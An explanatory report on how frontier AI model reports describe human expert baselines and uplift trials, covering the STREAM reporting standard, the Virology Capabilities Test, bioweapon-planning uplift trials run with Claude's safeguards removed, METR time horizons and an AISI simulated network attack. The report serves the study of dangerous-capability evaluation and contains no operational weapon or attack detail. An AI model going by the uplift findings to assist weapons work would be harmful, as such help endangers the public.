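# Reporting human expert baselines and uplift trials in frontier model reports

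## What human comparisons do in a model report

In a model report, an AI developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. The report, also called a system card, model card or safety card, is usually published alongside the model. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, it often covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers cite the results to support their claims about how risky the model is. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), found little consistency in how much detail developers give about these tests.

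Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is weak evidence about risk without a human score to compare it with. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60% of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That score is unremarkable if second-year students with a search engine get 85%, but if working biologists get 30%, the model has knowledge that normally takes years of training to acquire.

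### Two different comparisons

A human baseline is the score that people get, without the model's help, on the same test the model takes. Readers can use it to see whether the model does as well as those people.

An uplift trial tests whether people do a task better with an AI model than without it. Researchers give a treatment group access to the model and withhold it from a control group, which usually still has internet access. Both groups do the same task, and the researchers compare the results. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such trials or were running them, and point out that "uplift" is a bit of a misnomer, since some trials find that access to the model does not improve performance.

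Uplift trials include a control group because people can do a good deal without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which some participants had a version of the company's Claude model and the others had only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the participants with only the internet. If Anthropic had tested only the people with Claude, their success would have seemed to come from the model.

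The same post contains both kinds of comparison. One is a virology troubleshooting test built by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Within a year, successive Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts, who answered questions in their own speciality, to scoring comfortably above them. The other is a set of trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the treatment group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic calls these text-based trials imperfect proxies, because a real attempt would also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

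Matching experts and providing uplift are separate findings, so a developer that reports evidence for only one has not shown the other. A model can beat specialists on a written test and still do little for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a wrong answer, or lacks the manual skill to act on a right one. A model that falls well short of specialists can still help a beginner a great deal, because the beginner may start with almost no knowledge or skill. Paskov and colleagues note that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of a model's effects in practice, partly because multiple-choice tests leave out the user and the setting.

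### How capability thresholds depend on them

These comparisons matter because developers have written them into their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which such a framework requires stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds that involve human comparisons concern whether a model can help people with little expertise or replace experts.

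On biological and chemical weapons, three large developers have thresholds about helping the less skilled:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold for systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" produce and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. An undergraduate science degree is the example of a basic background.
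- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at a severe scale, relative to a baseline without generative AI.

All of these concern the difference a model makes to a person, so an uplift trial is the most direct evidence. But the trial may use a different comparison point from the framework. OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021 and Google's uses a world without generative AI, while a control group recruited today uses today's internet. Paskov and colleagues report that AI tools are now so common in everyday work that researchers find it hard to specify a control condition at all. A trial against today's internet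 may therefore understate the difference described in these two developers' thresholds.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well participants use a model now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial measures only how well they use it now, but a decision about release also has to consider how well they might use it later. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

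The thresholds for replacing experts are more demanding. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team using the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

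For AI research, Anthropic and Google set thresholds based on replacing whole groups of staff. One way for a model to meet Anthropic's threshold is to be able to fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Google's automation threshold is the ability to do the full work of any of its teams focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's "High" level is lower. It requires an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline.

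A human baseline is the obvious place to start when assessing whether a model can substitute for specialists, but it covers only a small part of that question. Specialists do more than answer written questions, and test scores don't measure cost, which Anthropic and Google both include in their AI research thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons combines substitution and uplift. It compares a team that has the model with a team that would need to hire a specialist, which is closer in form to an uplift trial than to an exam. A finding that the model outscored specialists on a benchmark is relevant to that comparison but doesn't settle it.

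Developers also do not let any single comparison decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance but treats those tests as proxies, and its final judgement also weighs how robust the methods were. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The thresholds also change, so a study designed around one wording may fit the next one badly. Anthropic (2026) revised its wording on novel weapons in May 2026, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

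### Testing the claim "the model outperforms experts"

In an invented example, a model report claims that "the model outperforms experts on laboratory troubleshooting, 60% to 52%." The claim gives precise figures but leaves out several things a reader would need to know to test it.

- What was the task? The reader needs the number and format of the questions, and whether the people and the model faced the same ones. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice benchmark, ProtocolQA, into open-ended questions for its o3 model report. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a human score from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison.
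- Who were the people? "Experts" might be professors answering questions in their own narrow field or graduate students from a neighbouring one. McCaslin and colleagues relay the complaint that model reports may place a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.
- Under what conditions did they work? A specialist with ten minutes, no reference books and no reason to try hard will score below the same specialist with a day, a library and a bonus. The model's conditions matter as well, including its tools and the number of attempts it had.
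- Which statistic is each number? The 52% could be the average expert, the median expert or the best one. If the 60% is the model's best run out of ten and the 52% is an average over people, the two numbers measure different things.
- How uncertain are the numbers? An eight-point gap can be solid or it can be noise, depending on how many people and questions stand behind it.

Researchers usually express that uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that shows how precisely a study has estimated a quantity. They mostly use 95% intervals, which means that if they repeated the study many times and computed a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. If eight experts produced the 52% average and their scores varied a lot, the interval might run from 38% to 66%. The model's 60% lies inside that range, so the data are compatible with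 experts of this kind matching or outperforming the model. With 200 experts and the same variation between them, the interval would shrink to roughly 50% to 54%.

More experts would not make the model's score more precise, though. If the test has 100 questions, and they represent a larger pool its designers could have used, the model's 60% score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

For uplift trials, the related idea is statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and it falls when people's results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model. A trial with low power will often find no uplift even when the model helps, so a finding of no uplift is hard to interpret without the sample size.

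Anthropic's 2024 laboratory trial had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. With so few people, one participant's good or bad week could shift a group's result. The tasks were also basic enough that the control group did well anyway, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic rightly described the pilot as no strong evidence one way or the other. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000.

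Low statistical power matters more when the developer has to rule something out. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training work towards such weapons, though it had not shown that the model would do so. Under that rule, an underpowered trial that finds no effect gives a developer almost no grounds for relaxing its safeguards, although a hurried reader could easily find the result reassuring.

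### Good studies and good reports

The quality of a study is separate from the quality of its reporting. A developer could recruit 200 well-chosen specialists, pay them properly, and give them the same questions as the model, but publish only one sentence with two percentages. Outside readers would have no way of knowing that the study was sound. Another developer could publish every detail of a comparison with three of its own employees. This disclosure would help readers see how weak the evidence is, but it would not make the evidence stronger.

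A study's soundness depends on how researchers design and run it. Full reporting lets readers find flaws but doesn't fix them. Paskov and colleagues group these flaws by three established kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures what researchers intended, so using a written plan to measure laboratory ability is a construct problem. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups, and it suffers when control participants get AI help. External validity is whether the result applies to other people and settings.

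For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues limit their standard to reporting and state that it does not address the quality of the underlying evaluations. A model report could meet all their criteria and still rest on a poor test. They cite the weapons-planning trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 model report as the kind of test that can provide valuable information, but warn that its value may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinise the method.

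Developers sometimes have decent reasons for thin reporting, so it doesn't prove that a study is weak. Details of a biological test can be hazardous, and Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often omit key parts of their methods on safety grounds. Of the 16 studies their interviewees discussed, three were unlikely to be published at all, for proprietary or security reasons. Developers also face commercial pressure and tend to write model reports on tight release schedules. But a reader who sees only "outperforms experts" can't tell a careful study with a withheld method from a careless one, and so has no good reason to give the claim the credit a careful study would deserve.

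## Who the experts were and how they were recruited

A developer that claims its model "outperforms experts" needs to define "expert", because a person's score can depend on their field, their degree, their years of practice, and whether they have done the tested task themselves.

Hands-on experience is probably the best guide to how well someone will do on a written test on troubleshooting cell cultures, though it is hard to judge from a CV. A virologist who models protein structures on a computer has the right job title but may still do badly. A doctorate shows research training, but a technician with a bachelor's degree who grows cells every week could well beat a PhD holder who last did it as a student. Years of practice can help or hurt, because senior scientists often spend their days on grants and supervision and leave the experiments to others.

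McCaslin and colleagues use made-up results to illustrate how experts' scores can depend on their field. In their example, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions in their main specialism and 58.3% on questions about a different topic. A model scoring 65% would be below the microbiologists' average on the first set of questions and above it on the second.

The right kind of expert also depends on the claim. Doctoral students are a sensible comparison if a developer wants to know whether its model can give a beginner the sort of advice a competent lab colleague would. But beating them is weak evidence if the capability threshold concerns replacing scarce, world-leading specialists, as Anthropic's does for novel weapons. McCaslin and colleagues warn that "expert" is open to wide interpretation and could include expertise with little bearing on the threat.

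### What STREAM asks for

Criterion 5(i-a) of STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, applies whenever a model report includes a human baseline. At minimum, the developer must state the total number of participants and their qualifications. For an "expert" baseline, the qualifications must include the participants' specific fields and either their education level or their relevant professional experience. For full credit, the developer must also briefly describe how it recruited them and disclose any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.

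All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if an outside organisation ran the baseline and published the details elsewhere. This is demanding for a developer that quotes a score from someone else's paper, but it is reasonable, because otherwise the reader has to look elsewhere to find out who the experts were.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a sample disclosure, with invented participants, to show what good reporting looks like. It describes 15 experts "in synthetic biology and bioweapons development". All hold PhDs: six in microbiology, four in synthetic biology, three in biochemistry and two in virology. They have between 4 and 28 years of professional experience, with an average of 12.3. Eight have published research on modifying pathogens, seven have worked in a high-containment (BSL-3) laboratory for dangerous pathogens, five have government or military experience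 of assessing biological threats, and three have served on committees that oversee dual-use research, which could also serve harmful ends. The fictional developer found them through a contractor's expert network, through referrals from the first participants, and by directly contacting researchers who had recently published papers. The developer acknowledges that 13 of the 15 were based in the US and that few had direct experience of weapons development.

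Those two short paragraphs help a reader judge whether the group suits the benchmark. Only two of the 15 hold a doctorate in virology, which matters if the benchmark is mainly about viruses. If it tests high-containment work, more than half of the group may never have done any. The use of referrals also matters, because people tend to recommend colleagues with similar training. The closing admission that the group has little direct experience of weapons development casts doubt on the opening description of them as experts in it.

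*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, gives a detailed description of its baseliners, the people who take a test so that researchers can compute a human baseline. Its designers recruited them separately from the experts who wrote the questions, and matched each person's expertise to the subfields of the tasks. Of the baseliners, 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. Those percentages fit a group of 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. Nearly half specialised in biology, a third in chemistry and the rest in physics. A third came from the United States, and the next largest groups came from Argentina and the United Kingdom. A reader who wants a baseline made up only of people with doctorates can see that about a quarter of this group had none, and give the baseline less weight.

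### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known expert baseline in this area comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

SecureBio, which led the work, recruited virologists to write questions by emailing them and by talking to dozens at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, according to its blog post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six on average. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio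 dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

For the baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists subsets of questions matched to their declared areas of expertise. This was a good decision. A specialist in one family of methods may know little about another, so a random selection of questions would have produced a lower and less meaningful score. However, the virologists reported their own expertise, and some may have claimed areas they had only dabbled in, which would lower the average.

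The 68 experts wrote the questions. SecureBio doesn't say in its post how many virologists took the test or whether they had to meet the same one-year requirement. It does report that o3 outperformed 94% of them on their matched questions. If each person counts as one win or one loss for the model, a share that rounds to 94% requires at least 16 people. A developer whose only source for the 22.1% was this post couldn't meet even the minimum in criterion 5(i-a).

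Some of the baseliners may also have written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compares beginners with and without AI help, describes the experts behind its baselines as people who "had not seen the question before". A virologist could still have written some questions and answered others. Writers who sat the test would know its style and the kind of answer the reviewers favoured, so any overlap would probably raise the baseline a little.

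### How virologists came to score 22.1%

The specialists' average of 22.1% in their own areas is low partly because of the scoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question showed the experts between 4 and 10 statements, and they had to pick out all the correct ones. A single mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. A score in the low twenties is therefore compatible with quite a lot of knowledge.

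SecureBio explains that each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists on how to solve the problem. It interprets the low average score as a sign that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Laboratory troubleshooting often has more than one defensible next step, and a virologist whose solution would have worked but differs from the key gets no credit. SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and treats them as a reason to ask how to measure progress once expert answers are no longer a reliable standard.

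The choice of questions lowered scores further. SecureBio wanted problems that people would likely fail without experienced guidance, and it removed those a web search could solve. A stuck researcher in a real laboratory would ask around, and the SecureBio author recalls taking pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues during a PhD. The baseliners could use the internet but couldn't consult colleagues.

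The VCT separates virologists from laypeople, which is some reassurance that a score on it reflects expertise. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT tasks to ten people without biology training, who averaged 5.1% with internet access and no AI. They list the expert score as 22.2%, over four times as high, even though the experts had at most 30 minutes per task and the beginners had up to 90.

### What the score supports

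The VCT result is decent evidence for the fairly narrow claim that virologists working alone on written troubleshooting problems, in areas they consider their own, agree with the reviewed answer about a fifth of the time, and that leading models agree with it more often. The matched comparison, in which o3 beat 94% of the virologists, is stronger evidence than the gap between o3's 43.8% and the virologists' 22.1%, because o3's score covers the whole test and each virologist saw only part of it.

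It doesn't show how those virologists, or the models, would do at a laboratory bench. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the VCT substantially more informative than the other two benchmarks that developers cite most often in this area, mainly because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely makes it into papers. But some tacit knowledge is physical, such as the feel for a procedure that comes with repetition, and multiple-choice tests generally can't measure that. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of this physical skill. They are still wary of inferring from multiple-choice results that a model would help an amateur, and they consider a low score better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

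If the baseliners resembled the question writers, they averaged six years of graduate-level research, which suggests that a typical baseliner was near the end of a doctorate or the start of a postdoctoral job. Their score is therefore a good benchmark for a knowledgeable colleague, but not for the best virologists in the world. SecureBio makes roughly the same comparison with a colleague when it writes that a student could now get guidance comparable to consulting a senior colleague.

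People who repeat the result tend to leave out these qualifications. A newsletter item, *AISN 52: An Expert Virology Benchmark*, describes the people who wrote and validated the questions as "PhD-level virologists", which many readers would take to mean that they all had doctorates. In TIME, Chow (2025), in *New Lab Partner*, reported the study as claiming that models outperform "Ph.D.-level virologists in problem-solving in wet labs", although the test consisted of questions answered on a screen. Anthropic, describing what appears to be the same test, called the human comparison group "world-class experts". None of these phrases is a gross distortion, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would imagine a rather different group from the one SecureBio set out to recruit. Later studies and model reports have also reused the virologists' score as a ready-made expert baseline.

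### How recruitment can shift the baseline

Very few developers could draw a random sample of the world's virologists, so most recruit the experts they can reach. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence from expert panels and internet surveys in other fields that recruitment introduces selection bias. In an AI baseline, the direction of that bias depends on where the experts were recruited and usually has to be reasoned out case by case.

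If the baseline is too low, the developer will announce that its model has passed experts before it has. If it is too high, a model can look safely below expert level when it has already caught up with most of the field. Using an unusually strong sample is therefore cautious when a developer claims that its model beats experts, but careless when it claims that the model falls short.

Experts from a single research group share supervisors, protocols and habits, so their baseline will be too high if the test covers what the group does every day and too low if it doesn't. It will almost certainly be too high if the same group wrote the answer key. Whatever the test covers, the experts' mistakes will be similar. Ten people who learned a technique from the same postdoc provide less information than ten who learned it separately, and the spread of their scores will make the baseline look more precise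 than it is.

A developer's own employees are convenient to recruit and can see confidential questions without much paperwork. On a written test, they will probably raise the baseline. They are likely to be strong candidates because they passed a competitive hiring process, they know how AI benchmarks work, and some may have seen similar questions. On questions about current bench practice, the effect could reverse, since a biologist at an AI company may not have done lab work for years. Employees also have a stake in the result. McCaslin and colleagues' specimen for human graders includes a statement that the graders have no ongoing conflicts of interest. Their specimen for baseliners has no equivalent, but one would be worth adding whenever the developer's own staff take the test.

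Security clearance matters when the questions are too sensitive for ordinary participants. People with clearance are more likely to have worked in government or defence laboratories, so they should score higher on questions about biological threats than most academics with the same degree. They may score lower on routine laboratory technique, particularly if their job has moved from experiments to analysis and policy. Most of them will also be citizens of one country. A developer that compares its model with cleared specialists on a threat-specific test has probably chosen a demanding baseline, and should say so if it reports that the model scored below it.

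Contractors from staffing platforms are more likely to lower the baseline. A platform can supply people with biology degrees within days, but a degree is easier to verify than recent practice in a particular technique. The people available for piecework may skew towards recent graduates and those between jobs, and anyone paid per question has a reason to hurry. A screening test would fix some of this by raising the average, and the report should mention it. Experienced contractors may have learned how to take such tests, which would offset part of the effect.

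The VCT recruited experts at a professional conference, which has its own selection bias. Attendees are active in the field, which is good for the baseline, but those willing to spend several hours on an AI project may be disproportionately junior or unusually curious about AI. It is hard to tell which of these would matter more.

### Scarcity, cost and privacy

One fair objection to asking for larger samples is that suitable people are scarce. If only 300 people have the expertise that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to, a sample of 15 is already one in twenty of them, and 50 are very unlikely to agree to spend a day on a benchmark. A small sample may then be the best anyone can do.

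Experts are also expensive. The fictional experts in one of STREAM's examples earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 for all 15, before bonuses and staff time. That is a trivial sum for a leading AI company, though less so for a university team, and a developer running a dozen benchmarks on every release would have to pay it many times over. Legal limits can be harder to get around. Another STREAM example describes a test covered by US export controls, where the developer could recruit only "US persons" and would need 6 to 12 months to get approval for each technical area. STREAM accepts high cost, legal constraints and safety risks as reasons to have no human baseline, provided the developer explains them. Full credit requires supporting details, such as a rough cost estimate.

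Privacy is the more awkward objection, because describing the experts can identify them. In a small field, a description such as "a virologist with military experience who has served on a dual-use oversight committee" might fit only one person. Some experts would rather not have their names linked to research on weapons, and could become targets if they were identified. STREAM explicitly allows developers to leave out details that would identify individual graders. Criterion 5(i-a) has no such exception for baseliners, but the standard generally lets developers withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent third party, who then vouches for them in the model report.

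A developer can avoid much of the privacy problem by reporting totals for the group instead of profiles of individuals. The STREAM specimen gives the number of participants with each type of experience without revealing who has which combination, and *SciPredict* does the same with percentages. Zhang and colleagues listed the education of each of their ten beginners. This carried little risk, since nobody could identify a participant from a bachelor's degree in film. It also let readers see that one member of the cohort the study calls "non-STEM" was studying for a degree in computer science. A list like that would be unwise for 15 weapons specialists. With a very small group, even totals may identify someone, and the developer might have to merge categories, for example by reporting "microbiology or virology" as one field. It could still publish the number of people, their lowest level of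 qualification and how it recruited them.

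## Time limits, tools and pay given to human baseliners

Even well-chosen experts can produce a misleading baseline, because their scores also depend on the conditions they work under. To get the best results from a model, developers try different prompts, add tools such as web search and allow several attempts. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and people need it too. In the examples that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, a fictional developer gives its human experts eight hours but has six researchers spend eight weeks getting the best out of its model across its in-house tests. The researchers generate five answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one.

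A low score from a rushed or poorly equipped expert makes the model look stronger. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this may lead a developer to overstate the risk, which is a fairly safe mistake if it only means that safeguards are added early. But when a developer claims that the model "outperforms experts", the same low score only makes the model look better than it is.

The time limit alone can determine whether a model or a human expert scores higher. Suppose a model scores 50 points on an open-ended programming task within half an hour and then stops improving. An engineer spends most of the first two hours reading the code and has 20 points by then, but reaches 70 after eight hours. The model wins if the limit is two hours and loses if it is eight. Both results are correct, so readers need to know the limit to interpret the comparison.

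### Criterion 5(i-c)

STREAM covers these conditions in criterion 5(i-c). The developer must at least report how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design tools. For full credit, it must also describe briefly how it motivated participants and how long they actually spent on a typical question. The developer must mention anything else about the testing environment that may have significantly affected performance, along with any problems it noticed, such as participants who ignored the instructions or weren't really trying. As with the experts' qualifications, all of this must appear in the model report itself.

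McCaslin and colleagues give a one-paragraph example of how to report baseliners' time limits, tools and pay. Its 15 fictional experts had eight hours for the whole test, a limit the developer chose after a pilot with three other experts. They worked remotely and could take breaks, and one person who had technical trouble in the first hour got an extra hour. They could use basic molecular modelling software and anything on the internet except AI assistants. They were paid $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% and $200 above 80%. They spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each question, with a range of 2 to 25 minutes. When surveyed afterwards, 14 of the 15 rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

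Readers can use the time spent per question to check whether the time limit kept experts from finishing. At 7.5 minutes each, experts could attempt 64 questions in eight hours. That would be more than enough time for a 50-question test, but at that pace they couldn't have attempted every question on a 100-question test, and their average score would understate what they knew.

The bonuses are less convincing, because even the top one adds only an eighth to the $1,600 an expert earns for working the full eight hours. Hourly pay does at least remove the incentive to hurry that payment per question creates. The survey is weak evidence of effort, since few people will tell a client who has just paid them that they didn't try hard.

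McCaslin and colleagues also advise test designers to imitate, in many cases, the conditions that potential attackers would work under. An attacker could spend weeks on a single problem, so the 30-minute limit on the Virology Capabilities Test does not imitate those conditions closely, though it may be reasonable for a written test.

### How METR timed and paid its baseliners

Some of the best-documented human baselines come from software. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. HCAST followed in 2025, with a wider range of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR combined RE-Bench and part of HCAST with 66 very short tasks to calculate what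 it calls a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR collected the human data.

The baseliners for the longer tasks were outside contractors with professional experience in the relevant field. Across the project, baseliners averaged about five years of such experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The contractors worked on the same software platform as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

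On HCAST, METR gave each contractor a target score and measured how long they took to reach it. On RE-Bench, METR gave contractors eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. It then averaged the scores of those who spent between seven and nine hours, and counted a model as successful if it reached that average.

The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up when a task looked hard, because they could move on to other tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of them successful. In an appendix, they report the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. The success rate is 51% by the first count and about 62% by the second.

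METR rated each HCAST task by the geometric mean of the successful times, leaving out failed attempts. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. For times of one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues say they left out the failures because collecting enough attempts to work out how success depends on time would have been impractical, and because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise.

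Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two engineers finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after eight, METR rates it as a three-hour task. A model that completes it gets credit for three hours of human work, which is probably too little. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may understate what models can do, especially on the longer tasks, where the contractors' success rate was often below 50%. This questionable choice about human data makes models look weaker, whereas a badly elicited baseline usually makes them look stronger.

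METR also applied its time-horizon formula to the contractors. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, although a horizon of eight hours might have been expected because METR paid them for up to that long. Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low and mainly blame the incentives.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online post, argues that these imperfect human results are still a better yardstick than a fixed 50% success rate. It proposes measuring the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. The result then depends heavily on how motivated the contractors were. A related discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, estimates that if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9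 minutes on this measure. The projected date for reaching human level changes less, from early to late 2026.

Familiarity with the work also affects how long people take. METR gave a few real problems from one of its own code repositories to the staff who maintained it and to contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The AI models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This is only suggestive because there were so few problems, but it is a good reason to ask whether "a task that takes an expert an hour" means an hour for someone who already knows the project.

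On very short tasks, overhead may take up a large part of the measured time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For the 66 shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR used its own employees and a custom web app that removed most of this overhead.

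### How estimated times enter the time horizon

METR's headline figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. For each model, METR fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives 0.5.

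Each task contributes one value of t. METR (2026) explains in a March note that this value comes from either observed human times or an estimate, and the formula treats both the same way. In the original study, 21 of the 169 tasks had estimated times. METR's researchers based some of these on trial runs that didn't follow the strict baseline rules and on times for similar tasks. *Think Fast (2026)*, a study that reuses the public part of HCAST, describes the estimate as a forecast by the task's creator. The creator already knows the solution, so they could easily underestimate how long a newcomer needs.

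Errors in these times change the models' measured horizons. Doubling every human time would double every model's horizon. If only the long tasks have the wrong times, the horizons of weak models barely change, because those models fail the long tasks anyway. The error then mostly affects the horizons of the strongest models, and it can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

This mattered less when models struggled with hour-long tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. As models improved, it needed longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) had released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. METR also revised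 the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks.

With the new tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the model's attempts. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for the possibility that most of the estimated times are too low or too high. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in each human time, and the overall trend held up well. They warn that systematic errors could affect forecasts more, since random errors partly cancel out but a shared bias doesn't.

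Kwa and colleagues also found a possible example of such a bias in SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors took considerably longer on the easiest problems. Using the annotators' times, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. The low estimates for easy problems may explain part of the gap, because they shrink the horizons of weaker models and make the later improvement look steeper.

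This problem does not undermine METR's long-run finding. According to Kwa and colleagues, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and no plausible error in the human times could produce an increase of that size. Precise claims about the newest models are much less secure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Most of the human times for tasks of that length are estimates. Epoch AI's guide to the data, *METR Time Horizons*, says that METR runs human baselining experiments "to obtain human completion times for these tasks", which is accurate for most of the short tasks but few of the long ones.

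### Human times without a stated method

METR tells readers which of its long tasks lack measured times, but other organisations often state a human time without explaining where it came from.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. The post refers readers to a paper for a fuller description of the simulation, but doesn't explain the estimate or what level of skill it assumes. A commentator's blog post, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), says AISI's figure for the same attack is 14 hours. Without a method, readers can't tell which number is better or whether they describe different kinds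 of people.

Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version. The 20-hour figure gives a rough idea of how much work the attack involves, but it isn't a human baseline because it doesn't measure how many people would succeed. Half of a group of security professionals might fail to finish in 20 hours, or nearly all of them might finish. The model's results also depend on its own limit. AISI let it process up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and found that it was still improving at that point.

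Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher "would need four to eight hours to reach 4x".

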